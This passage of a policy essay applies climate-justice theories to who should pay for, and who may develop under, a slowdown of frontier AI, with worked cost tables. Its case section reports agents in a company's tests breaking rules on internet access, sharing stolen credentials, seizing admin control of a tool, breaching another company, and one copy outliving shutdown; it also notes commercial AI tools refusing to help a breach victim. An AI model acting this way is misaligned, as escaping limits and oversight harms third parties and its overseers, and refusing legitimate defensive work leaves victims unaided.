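A company may reply that if it hadn't built its models, someone else would have. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Under the macro-version, which charges companies as a group, this is no excuse, because every company could say the same and nobody would pay. A company that made the race safer might deserve a smaller share of the costs, but it would have to show what would have happened without it, and rivals that joined the race because of it would dispute its claim.

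### Four hard cases

A country that starts frontier AI work today has not contributed to past risk, but it can't claim to be unaware of the dangers. Suppose it trains a model as capable as the best American one was two years earlier. That model would add little new danger while better ones are already in use, whereas each new coal plant adds to warming however many already exist. If the leaders then stopped and the newcomer went on to surpass them, it would become the main source of risk. Its share of the costs therefore depends on what others do.

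Caney would excuse a poor newcomer while it remained poor and charge it if it grew rich. This exemption would not entitle it to develop however it likes. In his essay for the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015), Shue compares claiming that freedom with rich countries' denial of historical responsibility. Both, he argues, let a country keep the benefits of growth at home while leaving the rest of the world to deal with the pollution.

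A company that releases a model with open weights can't take it back, and anyone can change the model or remove its safeguards. The company can therefore no longer bear the cost of slowing down by withholding that model. Because it gave the model away, it has gained little by Shue's measure, but it may have contributed a lot to the damage, which is Caney's measure. Damage seems the better measure here, since otherwise a firm could escape all responsibility by charging nothing.

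Responsibility should still be shared with whoever misuses the model. A California law in force since January, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), lends some support to this. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI. None of them can escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the law doesn't decide how much each should pay.

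Open weights also reduce some risks. After the July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI tools, which refused because they couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, the company then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, to review more than 17,000 actions and help contain the breach. A fair charge on open developers would have to account for such uses, but nobody has a good way to measure them.

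It seems reasonable to charge nothing to a state that only hosts data centres, but to expect it to inspect a site or cut off its electricity when asked. Climate accounts usually count emissions where they occur, so a country is responsible for emissions from the power stations it hosts. Under the same rule for AI, Malaysia would pay for a Californian company's training run, although it gains some construction work and tax and has no say in the design. Most of Malaysia's data centres probably serve ordinary customers anyway. A host that advertised itself as a refuge from other countries' limits would be a full contributor.

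**The July 2026 breach.** Here the cause is identifiable, so the micro-version applies. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, piece together 64 days of events, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- On May 26 an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet against the rules, and didn't shut it down.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including stolen credentials, through an internal tool they had turned into a message board. Staff advised that the test need not stop.
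- On July 5 another alert showed that agents had gained administrator control of that tool. OpenAI applied partial fixes and resumed the tests on July 7.
- From July 10 to 13, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face.
- OpenAI shut down the research models on July 23, and found one last copy still running on July 29.

Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reported that OpenAI employees stressed at a security conference that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". Lack of intent doesn't excuse OpenAI much. Shue would hold it responsible even for harm it couldn't foresee, and Caney excuses only people who had no way of knowing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Although Shue and Caney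 disagree about ignorance, both would therefore hold OpenAI responsible.

Not every victim seems to share the blame. Modal Labs, the second company the agents entered, told Fortune (2026) that the breach involved no flaw in its own systems.

OpenAI's responsibility doesn't determine how much it should pay. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of compute, so that the community around his company could build cyber defences. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million doesn't measure Hugging Face's losses, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal.

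The Next Web presents two readings of the breach. If the agents escaped on their own, the whole field has a new problem. If an engineer set up the test environment badly, one company made a mistake and owes an apology. Under the contribution principle, that company would also owe its victims for the staff time and money they spent on repairs, but this would probably come to much less than $100 million. If the whole field has a new problem, a defence fund makes sense, but every frontier developer should pay into it. Fortune reported that Anthropic found three similar cases among its own agents. Delangue mixes the two readings by blaming one firm while asking for money to address an industry-wide problem.

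The lawsuit over the breach seeks a court order instead of money. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, asked a California court to bar OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that OpenAI considers the case meritless. If the nonprofit wins, OpenAI would have to pay for safer testing, a mitigation cost, but the victims would still bear their own repair costs.

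### When the contributors can't or won't pay

Caney concludes that the "polluter pays" principle should cover only part of the cost of climate change. Polluters who have exceeded their fair quota since 1990 should compensate others. The most advantaged people in the world should cover the costs left by polluters who are dead, were excusably ignorant or refuse to pay, and should also build institutions that discourage refusal. He admits that this is unfair to rich people who have behaved well, but he thinks that charging the poor or leaving the victims unprotected would be worse.

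With AI, the main gap would be contributors who refuse to do their share, since few are dead or ignorant of the risk. Caney's remedy works less well in that case, because extra restraint by the others can't make up for one developer that insists on building a dangerous system. The others could pay for better defences or pay the developer to stop, but paying it to stop would reward the party that had contributed most to the danger.

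## Should those who benefit, or those who can afford it, pay?

Charging those who create the risk may not raise enough money. Some will refuse to pay, and several groups that have profited greatly from AI, such as chip makers' shareholders, have little control over the danger. Writers on climate justice also suggest charging people because they benefited or because they can afford to pay.

People have applied the beneficiary principle, under which those who benefit should pay, to two kinds of gain. Some people gain from frontier AI, such as an investor who bought Nvidia shares in 2022. Others gain from restraint, such as a child who survives to adulthood because nobody built a dangerous model. Who pays, and how much, depends heavily on which kind of gain is charged.

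### Paying because you gained from AI

The political theorist Edward Page argues in *Give it up for climate change* (2012) that the states benefiting most from the activities behind climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. He compares two versions of this view and prefers one he calls the "unjust enrichment" principle.

The term "unjust enrichment" comes from private law. If a bank credits your account with $10,000 by mistake, you have done nothing wrong, but you must return the money because you have no claim to it. On this reasoning, a country that grew rich on coal owes something even if nobody there could have known about warming. Shue's Belgian would likewise have to pay because he inherited the gains from his country's factories.

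For AI, this includes groups that the contribution principle mostly leaves out, such as South Korea's chip exporters and the rich households that own most American shares. Few of them decide which models get trained.

It is hard to say which of the beneficiaries' gains are unjust. Money received through a bank error is easy to identify as an unjust gain, but Nvidia sold its chips at prices its customers accepted, and more than half of the world's AI compute probably goes to work outside the frontier companies. Nvidia's profit is unjust only to the extent that it came from exposing other people to a danger they hadn't accepted, and nobody has a good way to calculate that share.

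What people gain from AI is also a poor measure of the danger they create. If beneficiaries paid, a loss-making laboratory would owe little, as it would under Shue's minimum, although its founders may own shares worth billions. The farmers in Telangana who benefited from the AI weather forecast would owe something unless governments exempted people on low incomes.

A slowdown would also lower chip makers' share prices, shrinking the gains just as governments tried to tax them. Governments could tax past profits instead, but many of the investors who made them would have sold their shares by then.

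This version of the principle therefore seems better as a fallback than as the main rule. Much of its appeal in the climate debate comes from the fact that many polluters have died and left their gains to others, which has barely happened with AI.

### Paying because you gain from restraint

A town that builds a sea wall might charge each household according to the value of the home the wall protects, even though nobody in the town caused the sea to rise. Dividing the cost of a slowdown this way requires estimating what the extra safety is worth to each person, which economists usually measure in money.

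If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and Jones uses $10 million for Americans. The figure depends on income because it measures what people would give up. A Malawian who earns $1,000 a year would have to skip meals to spend $100 on a tiny gain in safety, while an American engineer would hardly notice the expense.

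The simplest assumption is that the amount rises in proportion to income. In Jones's models it rises faster than that.

If a slowdown cut everyone's chance of dying by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10,000 to the average American. If that value is proportional to income, it would be worth about $100 to someone with a hundredth of that income. The total would be about $3.5 trillion for the United States and $65 billion for the low-income countries, which have nearly twice as many people. If people paid in proportion to their benefit, Americans would together pay more than fifty times as much.

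Although that looks generous to poor countries, the same prices can work against them when harm is measured in money. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) calculates what each country would owe for climate change by subtracting the harm it suffers from the harm it does to others. Middle-income countries with carbon-heavy economies end up owing money, while the richest countries are creditors alongside the poorest, partly because damage to rich countries has such a high monetary value. The result also depends on counting current emissions and ignoring historical ones. It would make sense to use money when deciding who pays for a slowdown, but to count lives equally when deciding whom it should protect.

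Poor countries might also prefer money to protection from AI risks. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that if rich countries spent heavily on cutting emissions to help developing countries fifty years later, those countries "would clamor to receive the resources immediately", according to *The neglected contributions of Thomas C. Schelling* (2026). He also noticed that economic models of climate policy gave nothing to Chinese people alive at the time while treating future Chinese people "as part of the family". This argument is weaker for AI, because people who fear an AI catastrophe mostly expect it within years or decades. Still, a health minister who thinks the danger is remote, and whose hospitals lack malaria drugs, could reasonably want the money now.

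People who haven't been born yet would gain most from restraint. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for only a thousand years, those people would outnumber everyone alive today by about fifteen to one, and human extinction would prevent all of those births. Philosophers disagree about whether being born is a benefit. If it is, dividing the costs strictly by benefit would assign almost all of them to people who can't pay because they don't exist yet.

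### Can future people pay after all?

The philosopher John Broome thinks they can, through what he calls "efficiency without sacrifice". *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley 2016) explains the idea with two islands. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. If the Windward Islanders regularly float presents downwind, however, they can clean up their factories a little and keep some of the presents for themselves, so that both islands end up better off and neither makes a sacrifice.

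The Windward Islanders stand for the present generation, which leaves its descendants greenhouse gases but also roads, cities and natural resources. If that generation spends more on cutting emissions and less on roads, it can consume as much as before. Its descendants get fewer roads but a safer climate, and are better off overall.

Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would sell very long-term bonds to fund clean energy and compensate people who would otherwise lose from the switch. The extra borrowing would raise interest rates, which would discourage conventional investment and free labour and materials for clean energy. Future taxpayers would repay the debt.

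Pensions could have the same effect even if the present generation cared only about itself. Young workers would pay larger pensions to the old people who had agreed to cut emissions. When those workers retired, they would collect larger pensions from the generation that enjoyed the better climate.

Governments could finance a slowdown in a similar way. If they borrowed $1 trillion at 3% above inflation to compensate those who lose from it, they would owe $2.4 trillion in today's prices after thirty years. If world output grew 2% a year in the meantime, repaying the debt would take 1.1% of a single year's output, which is little to pay for avoiding even a small chance of catastrophe.

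Cutting emissions to limit climate change uses up resources now, whereas slowing AI development frees some, because companies build fewer data centres. The loss comes later as forgone growth, so the debt would mostly have to move money from people living in, say, 2070 to people living in the 2030s.

Broome and Foley admit that their plan isn't ideal. If you unjustly harm someone every day and she pays you to stop, you are both better off, but you have still wronged her. They say that emitters have no right to compensation and that most of the gains should go to poor people and to those who have emitted little. They also accept that the best outcome would require the present generation to consume somewhat less. They settle for a plan without sacrifice because negotiators have refused every plan that requires it.

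Critics doubt that the plan would work even on those terms. The philosopher Rob Lawlor argues that it depends on disputable assumptions and could harm both present and future generations. In the case of AI, a government might borrow money to compensate the companies and then let the slowdown lapse, leaving its successors with both the debt and the dangers of frontier AI.

Caney's point about the Belgian raises another problem. A slowdown would change which children are born, so nobody alive in 2100 could say it had made them better off. In *Efficiency and future generations*, Broome offers a new definition of efficiency under which his argument still holds. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, a list of his work, he concedes that the new definition makes the argument less significant in practice.

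Broome and Foley argue that literally nobody need lose from controlling climate change. That can't be true of slowing AI if better models would have cured diseases sooner. Money borrowed by issuing bonds could not fully compensate a cancer patient who dies waiting for a drug, though it could reduce the loss by paying for his care or supporting his family.

### No country worse off

Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, apply a similar condition to states. They hold that a climate treaty should leave every state that joins better off. They admit that this rules out nearly all the major proposals, and they urge negotiators to stop using climate treaties to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth.

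The invented figures below, in billions of dollars, show what their condition would mean for a slowdown.

| | Gain from lower risk | Loss from the slowdown | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 400 | −100 |
| Europe and Japan | 300 | 100 | +200 |
| Poor countries | 200 | 50 | +150 |

The world gains $250 billion, but the United States loses $100 billion and won't sign unless someone pays it at least that much. If poor countries paid, people who had never trained a model would be paying the richest large country to stop endangering them. Critics object that requiring this compensation makes poor victims pay.

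The condition doesn't require that, however. Europe and Japan could pay the whole $100 billion and still have a net gain of $100 billion. But the condition does rule out any treaty that leaves the United States with a net loss, even if American companies created most of the risk. It therefore conflicts with the contribution principle whenever the main contributor would lose by joining.

Posner and Weisbach can answer that no world government exists to force states to join, and that poor countries would be better off with an ungenerous treaty than with none. *Climate Justice*, a review of their book in the *Michigan Law Review*, agrees that too aggressive ethical claims could derail a climate agreement. But the reviewer thinks Posner and Weisbach give justice too small a role, because rich countries have a special responsibility for the problem and should accept stricter limits.

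Their condition could also reward recklessness. If the United States planned to race harder, so that stopping would cost it $700 billion instead of $400 billion, the payment it would need in order to sign would rise from $100 billion to $400 billion. The other countries would gain only $350 billion between them, so they would have to refuse, and there would be no treaty. A country that expected to receive payments would also have a reason to exaggerate its plans, and negotiators would have to agree on what it would have done without a treaty.

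### Paying because you can afford it

Under the ability-to-pay principle, those with the most resources should pay the most, whoever caused the problem. If a stranger pushes a child into a canal, the best swimmer on the bank should rescue her, even though the stranger is to blame. She could drown while they argue over whose job it is.

Charging the rich also reduces the total loss of well-being, since a dollar matters less to a rich person. For AI, dividing costs by ability to pay has a practical advantage too, because governments disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and who made them so, but they know roughly how much their countries earn. A government that thought the danger was small could still accept its share of whatever total it agreed to.

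The main objection to the ability-to-pay principle is that it ignores fault. Switzerland is about as rich per person as the United States and does far less frontier AI work, yet its people would pay about as much each. A middle-income country could develop frontier AI recklessly and pay less than a rich one that had banned frontier training.

The canal example suggests a partial reply. The swimmer goes in first, but afterwards she can ask the stranger to pay for her ruined coat. Similarly, rich countries could pay for protection now and recover the money later from those at fault. This works only if someone can make those at fault pay. Caney's proposal combines the two principles by charging the advantaged only for what polluters leave unpaid.

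### An index that combines fault and wealth

Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *Greenhouse Development Rights*, turned a similar combination into a formula for dividing the cost of climate policy. It works in five steps:

1. **Set an income threshold.** This is the level at which people start to have a little money left after meeting their basic needs. The best-known version puts it at $7,500 a year, adjusted for local prices. People below it owe nothing.
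2. **Measure capacity.** Add up all the income above the threshold. If a country has three people, earning $5,000, $10,000 and $50,000, its capacity is $0 + $2,500 + $42,500 = $45,000.
3. **Measure responsibility.** Add up past emissions since a chosen year, usually 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold.
4. **Weight the two.** Express each country's capacity (*C*) and responsibility (*R*) as shares of the world total and combine them as *aC* + *bR*. The weights *a* and *b* add up to 1, and Greenhouse Development Rights (2009) sets both at 0.5 in its standard case.
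5. **Multiply by the bill.** A country with 20% of the world's capacity and 10% of its responsibility has an index of 15%, so it pays $15 of every $100.

An engineer in Bangalore therefore adds as much to India's capacity as an equally wealthy engineer in Munich adds to Germany's. Even a poor country owes something if it has a rich middle class, which addresses the complaint that exempting poor countries shelters their millionaires. But the index only sets how much each country owes, so a government could still raise the money through a tax on bread, which would fall most heavily on the poor.

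### Dividing a bill of $100 billion

Suppose governments agreed to spend $100 billion a year on inspections, safety research and help for people made worse off by a slowdown. The index can divide this bill if AI compute replaces past emissions as the measure of responsibility. Compute has no obvious equivalent of the emissions people need to survive, so all of it counts here.

Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72% of compute has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts all of Europe, including Britain and Norway, at roughly 5%, so 4% seems reasonable for the European Union. There is no good figure for India, but assuming 1% leaves 13% for everyone else.

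Capacity takes more work. After American inflation since 2005, the threshold of $7,500 becomes about $12,500. A country's share of income above it depends on average income and on inequality, and a standard curve for incomes, the log-normal, gives

**share above threshold = Φ(d) − (T/m) × Φ(d − s), where d = ln(m/T)/s + s/2**

Here *T* is the threshold, *m* is average income, *s* measures how spread out incomes are, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Average income, adjusted for local purchasing power, is about $93,000 in the United States, $66,000 in the European Union, $31,000 in China and $13,000 in India. The calculation uses *s* = 0.54 for the European Union, where incomes are more equal, and 0.74 for the others. The figure for the rest of the world is a rough average of its rich and poor countries. Multiplying each share by output at market exchange rates gives capacity.

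| | Yearly output | Share above threshold | Capacity | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32 trillion | 87% | $27.8 trillion | 33% |
| European Union | $22 trillion | 81% | $17.8 trillion | 21% |
| China | $20 trillion | 62% | $12.4 trillion | 15% |
| India | $4 trillion | 30% | $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| Rest of the world | $42 trillion | 60% | $25.2 trillion | 30% |

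The equal mix is the average of the two shares. For the United States, 0.5 × 72 + 0.5 × 33 = 52.5.

| | By contribution | By capacity | Equal mix | Equal mix, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $72 billion | $33 billion | $52.5 billion | $150 |
| European Union | $4 billion | $21 billion | $12.5 billion | $28 |
| China | $10 billion | $15 billion | $12.5 billion | $9 |
| India | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.70 |
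| Rest of the world | $13 billion | $30 billion | $21.5 billion | $5 |

The weights matter most to the United States and the European Union. Each ten points of weight moved from capacity to contribution adds $3.9 billion to what the United States pays and takes $1.7 billion off what the European Union pays, so the two could disagree about the weights even if they agreed on everything else. India pays about $1 billion under any weighting.

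The capacity column depends heavily on exchange rates, because a dollar buys much more in China and India than in the United States. Measuring output by what it buys locally, as the original index does, would cut the American capacity bill from $33 billion to about $20 billion, raise China's from $15 billion to about $20 billion, and raise India's to about $4 billion. Market rates seem fairer if the money pays for chips and other goods sold at world prices, and local prices seem fairer if it pays for people's time.

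The choice of compute measure affects China most. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's compute at about 11% by electricity use and about 5% by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. By number of chips, China's share is about 18%, according to Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). Its contribution could therefore be anywhere from $5 billion to $18 billion. Counting power or chips would also charge China more for having worse hardware, which is hard to defend when American export controls are part of the reason its hardware is worse.

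All these figures include compute used to serve ordinary customers. If only frontier training counted, the United States and China would owe nearly all of the contribution bill, and the European Union and India would owe almost nothing.

Removing the income threshold would more than double India's capacity bill, to about $3.3 billion, and cut the US bill to about $27 billion. The threshold makes the largest proportional difference to countries where most people's incomes are below it.

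A country may also ask for credit for its own losses from the slowdown. In the earlier estimate for a strict one-year slowdown, the United States loses about $770 billion. If developing countries missing from that estimate also lose 0.8% of their output, the world loses about $2.2 trillion, and the American share is 35%. If payments were based on capacity alone, the United States would already have paid slightly more than its share. Under the equal mix, it would still owe other countries nearly $400 billion.

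## Who may keep developing under a limit

If governments cap the compute used for frontier AI, they have to decide who may use the allowed amount, as well as who pays for the slowdown. A country might care more about its access to compute than about its share of a $100 billion fund. Climate negotiators face the same problem when they cap emissions, and they have argued mainly over four rules for dividing the allowed emissions.

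**Grandfathering** means giving out allowances in proportion to past or present use. When the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, governments gave companies most of their permits free, largely according to their past emissions. Kyoto's targets for rich countries worked similarly, with each country promising a percentage change from its own 1990 emissions, so heavy polluters could keep emitting more than their neighbours. Defenders say that people have built their lives around what they use now and need time to adjust, while critics say the rule rewards those who took the most.

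**Equal shares per head** would give each country an allowance in proportion to its population. The Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued for dividing greenhouse gas emissions this way in 1991, because they believed the atmosphere belongs to everyone equally.

**Contraction and convergence** combines the two approaches. In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed that total emissions should shrink every year while countries' shares moved from grandfathered to equal per person by an agreed date. Versions of the plan usually base shares on each country's population in a set year, so that no government gains a larger share through later population growth.

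**Exemptions for basic needs** come from Shue's *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Shue thought it unfair to ask poor people to give up necessities so that richer people could keep luxuries. A rice farmer's methane and a luxury car's exhaust may warm the planet equally, but the farmer has to emit methane to grow his food. Shue would therefore set aside the emissions people need to live on before anyone divides or trades the rest.

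### Sharing a cap on compute

Suppose three countries use 100 units of compute a year to train frontier models. The leader has 300 million people and uses 80 units, its rival has 1.2 billion people and uses 18, and a latecomer has 1.5 billion people and uses 2. They agree to cut the total to 60.

| | Leader | Rival | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the cap | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Grandfathering | 48 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
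| Contraction and convergence, halfway through | 27 | 17.4 | 15.6 |
| Equal shares per head | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Basic needs first, the rest grandfathered | 39.6 | 13.4 | 7 |

The last row sets aside 12 units for basic needs, or 4 for every billion people, and grandfathers the other 48.

The real distribution is nearly as uneven. The United States has most of the world's AI compute but only 4% of its people, so the US government would not sign an agreement that gave each person an equal allowance, which would cut the country's share by more than 90%.

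Climate economists would ease this problem by letting countries trade units. In the example, the latecomer can use only 2 of its 30 units, so it could sell 28, and the rival could sell the 6 it doesn't need. The leader would end up with 40 units, nearly as many as grandfathering would give it, but would have to pay the other two for most of them.

Trading suits carbon better than compute. The rival might rather leave its 6 units idle than sell them to the country it is racing. A single company that bought enough allowances could also train a far more dangerous model than any of the sellers could have, even though the total stayed at 60. But without trading, the latecomer would have a reason to build a frontier industry from nothing to avoid wasting its 30 units, which would add a third competitor to the race.

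Equal shares also have less moral force for AI than for emissions. People need energy to cook and keep warm, so a fair share of the atmosphere protects something they can't do without. Hardly anyone needs a frontier training run in the same way. Poor people mostly need access to existing models and some cheap work to adapt them to local languages. A cap on frontier training alone wouldn't restrict either, so Shue's exemption is the easiest of the four rules to apply. It is harder to apply when someone wants to train a frontier model to design a malaria vaccine. The need is real, but a general-purpose model that can design vaccines can do many other things, and a company could claim a medical purpose for almost any model.

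The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps the size of each training run, with the same ceiling for every developer, so it does not have to divide a total among countries. With a ceiling of 10 units per run, a leader that had planned a run of 40 must give it up, while the latecomer loses nothing. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a ceiling would slow progress without stopping it, since better training data and algorithms would keep improving models. Those improvements would probably favour the leader, which employs more of the best researchers.

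### Would a freeze lock in the leader's advantage?

A freeze looks like a form of grandfathering, since the country that is ahead when the rule starts stays ahead only because it got there first. Countries behind it lose the chance to catch up, which may matter more to them than a year's economic growth if frontier models come to determine who has the best weapons, software and science. They can also point to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which allows only some states to have nuclear weapons.

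Even a superpower dislikes a limit that keeps it behind its rival. SALT I, the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreement, held each side's missile launchers at about their existing number, which left the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. Although the United States had more warheads and bombers to compensate, Congress passed a resolution asking that no later treaty leave the country with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

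Amodei has used the same history to argue for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. ABC News quotes him as saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", much as missile caps limited destruction while each side kept its deterrent. But deterrence can survive unequal arsenals, because a country with 1,000 missiles can still destroy an attacker that has 1,600. Nobody knows whether a country with the second-best AI would have a comparable deterrent. Amodei's assurance is also addressed to the leader. If the leader gives up little advantage, the follower gains little, which is the follower's complaint.

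Defenders of a freeze have three replies.

Under a limit, a latecomer could still use existing AI. Finke expects that people could go on using systems at least as powerful as today's, and for a country where few people have internet access, that is most of what AI could offer for several years. But access can depend on someone else's permission, as Anthropic's customers learned from the June suspension. Open-weight models don't have this problem.

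The leader also gives up the most. On the earlier estimate, a strict one-year slowdown would cost the United States up to $770 billion and low-income countries about $5 billion. The United States would lose so much because it has a large lead, and it would still be ahead after the slowdown.

The American lead over China, which Finke puts at around seven months, might close under a limit, depending on how negotiators write it. If everyone must stop where they are, the gap stays the same. If governments instead set a ceiling at the leader's current level, the follower can keep working until it reaches that level. At its present pace and with enough chips, China would catch up after seven months and spend the last five months of a one-year limit level with the United States. The two governments can therefore be expected to disagree over which to adopt, since a ceiling favours the follower and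 a full halt favours the leader.

Neither version changes much for Malawi, which wasn't going to train a frontier model in the next five years anyway. The entrenchment objection applies best to countries such as India, Brazil or France, which have enough engineers and money to join the frontier but haven't yet. It seems to me a strong objection to an indefinite halt.

 Against a ceiling with a fixed end date it is much weaker, because those countries could use the time to catch up.

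### Rules written by the leaders

Companies that are behind have a similar complaint. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells AI to banks, telecoms networks and defence ministries. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that a few dominant companies would set the standards for everybody and decide how fast the technology moves. He calls this "a cartel by any other name". According to The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), he doesn't want a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" in charge of safety.

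Gomez's main precedent is the American market for bond ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission named three firms as official raters and never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The firms took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top marks to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

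Safety rules can unintentionally hurt small companies. If outside evaluation costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. Allocating compute by past use (grandfathering) would be harsher, since a start-up with no past use would get nothing. Europe's carbon market reserves some permits for new entrants, and a cap on compute could include a similar reserve.

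Gomez has an interest too, because his company, Cohere, competes with the companies he criticises. A ceiling on the largest training runs would restrict those companies long before it restricted Cohere, which trains smaller models, and would give Cohere time to catch up. His argument is stronger against standards and tests that the leaders design than against a ceiling on compute.

Dave Karpf has spent years analyzing tech executives' manifestos. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei means what he says, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them once they hindered it.

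Karpf is most sceptical about the outside evaluators who would work inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineer at the next desk will eventually apply for the engineer's job. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

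Governments could address most of these complaints without dropping the limit. They could set the thresholds themselves, publish criteria that any evaluator can meet, and pay evaluators from a levy on developers. They would still need the companies' technical knowledge, so the companies would keep some influence. If the US government set the thresholds, foreign rivals could direct Gomez's complaint at Washington.

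### Do countries owe different duties on AI?

In September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about American tech leaders' calls for a slowdown. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Two weeks later, another reporter asked whether China's new dialogue with the United States meant its position had changed. Guo repeated the point about the UN and presented the dialogue as an addition to the UN channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

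Developing countries mostly talk about rights and access:

- China's deputy foreign minister told a UN meeting that all countries "have the right to AI development" and that wealthy nations must not have governance to themselves, as Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, records.
- The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Brazil, declared in July 2025 that every country may develop AI, whatever its stage of development. They warned against technical standards that keep out smaller companies and poorer economies, and against a few actors controlling AI as capable as people.
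- Developing countries at the UN want rules on AI to come with money, training and technology from rich countries, according to G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026).
- Delegates at a July conference in Shanghai feared that advanced computing was concentrating in rich economies, as Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported.

None of the first three statements uses the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" or mentions a cap on compute. A right to develop AI doesn't obviously include a right to train the most dangerous models, just as a right to nuclear power doesn't include a right to nuclear weapons. But a cap would probably strengthen the demand for access, because a country that agrees not to build its own frontier models has a better claim to use those built elsewhere.

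The climate principle appears openly in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. It complains that only 7 of the UN's 193 members had joined all seven of the main AI governance initiatives while 118 had joined none, so poor countries bear the burden of complying with rules they had no part in writing. Citing the UN climate convention as precedent, it proposes giving countries duties according to their level of development, technological capacity and ability to govern AI, with leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models.

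China would be hard to classify under these criteria. It speaks alongside developing countries at the UN, and its income per person is still well below that of rich countries, but it ranks second in the world in technological capacity. A list of leading countries based on income might leave China out, as the 1992 climate annex did, while one based on frontier compute would place it alongside the United States.

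*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) credits India's campaigning with much of the differentiated wording in the Paris Agreement, which says developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts across their economies and only encourages developing ones to move that way. India had leverage because it was one of the largest emitters, and a climate deal without it would have achieved much less. Most developing countries have no frontier AI work to withhold, so to win similar terms on AI they would have to bargain with other things, such as sites for data centres or votes at the UN.

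Some writers apply the principle to AI's emissions, which is a separate matter. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) argues for reviving it because data centres add to warming while the benefits of AI go to a few privileged countries. The United States alone had 39.5% of the data-centre zones of four big cloud companies. The climate reasoning applies directly to emissions, since negotiators can count tonnes and compare them with past pollution.

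Responsibility for emissions doesn't carry over to limits on AI. Two identical training runs, one on Norwegian hydropower and one on coal, produce very different emissions but the same frontier risk. A data centre that runs video recommendations emits a lot and adds almost no frontier risk. A country could therefore owe a great deal for AI's emissions and nothing for a slowdown, or the reverse.

Different duties for different countries seem reasonable for paying, reporting and inspections, but are harder to defend for the compute ceiling. A country below the ceiling needs no exemption from it. The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra years to give up harmful chemicals, but extra years above a compute ceiling would let a latecomer become the main danger.

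### How a limit ends, and who moves first

Whether a limit is fair also depends on how it ends. Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July, surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies exactly when its purpose has been met. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may withdraw. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a ceiling on training runs and cannot switch off one another's chips, so a country that cheated would mainly risk its reputation.

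The table lists some ways to relax such a limit. The middle column gives Finke's rating of how accurately each would reflect whether the risk had fallen.

| What relaxes the limit | Accuracy | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Whoever holds the most chips that day |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Developers, who might hide incidents |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Companies whose methods the experts accept |
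| A joint international project | Medium | The countries that run it |
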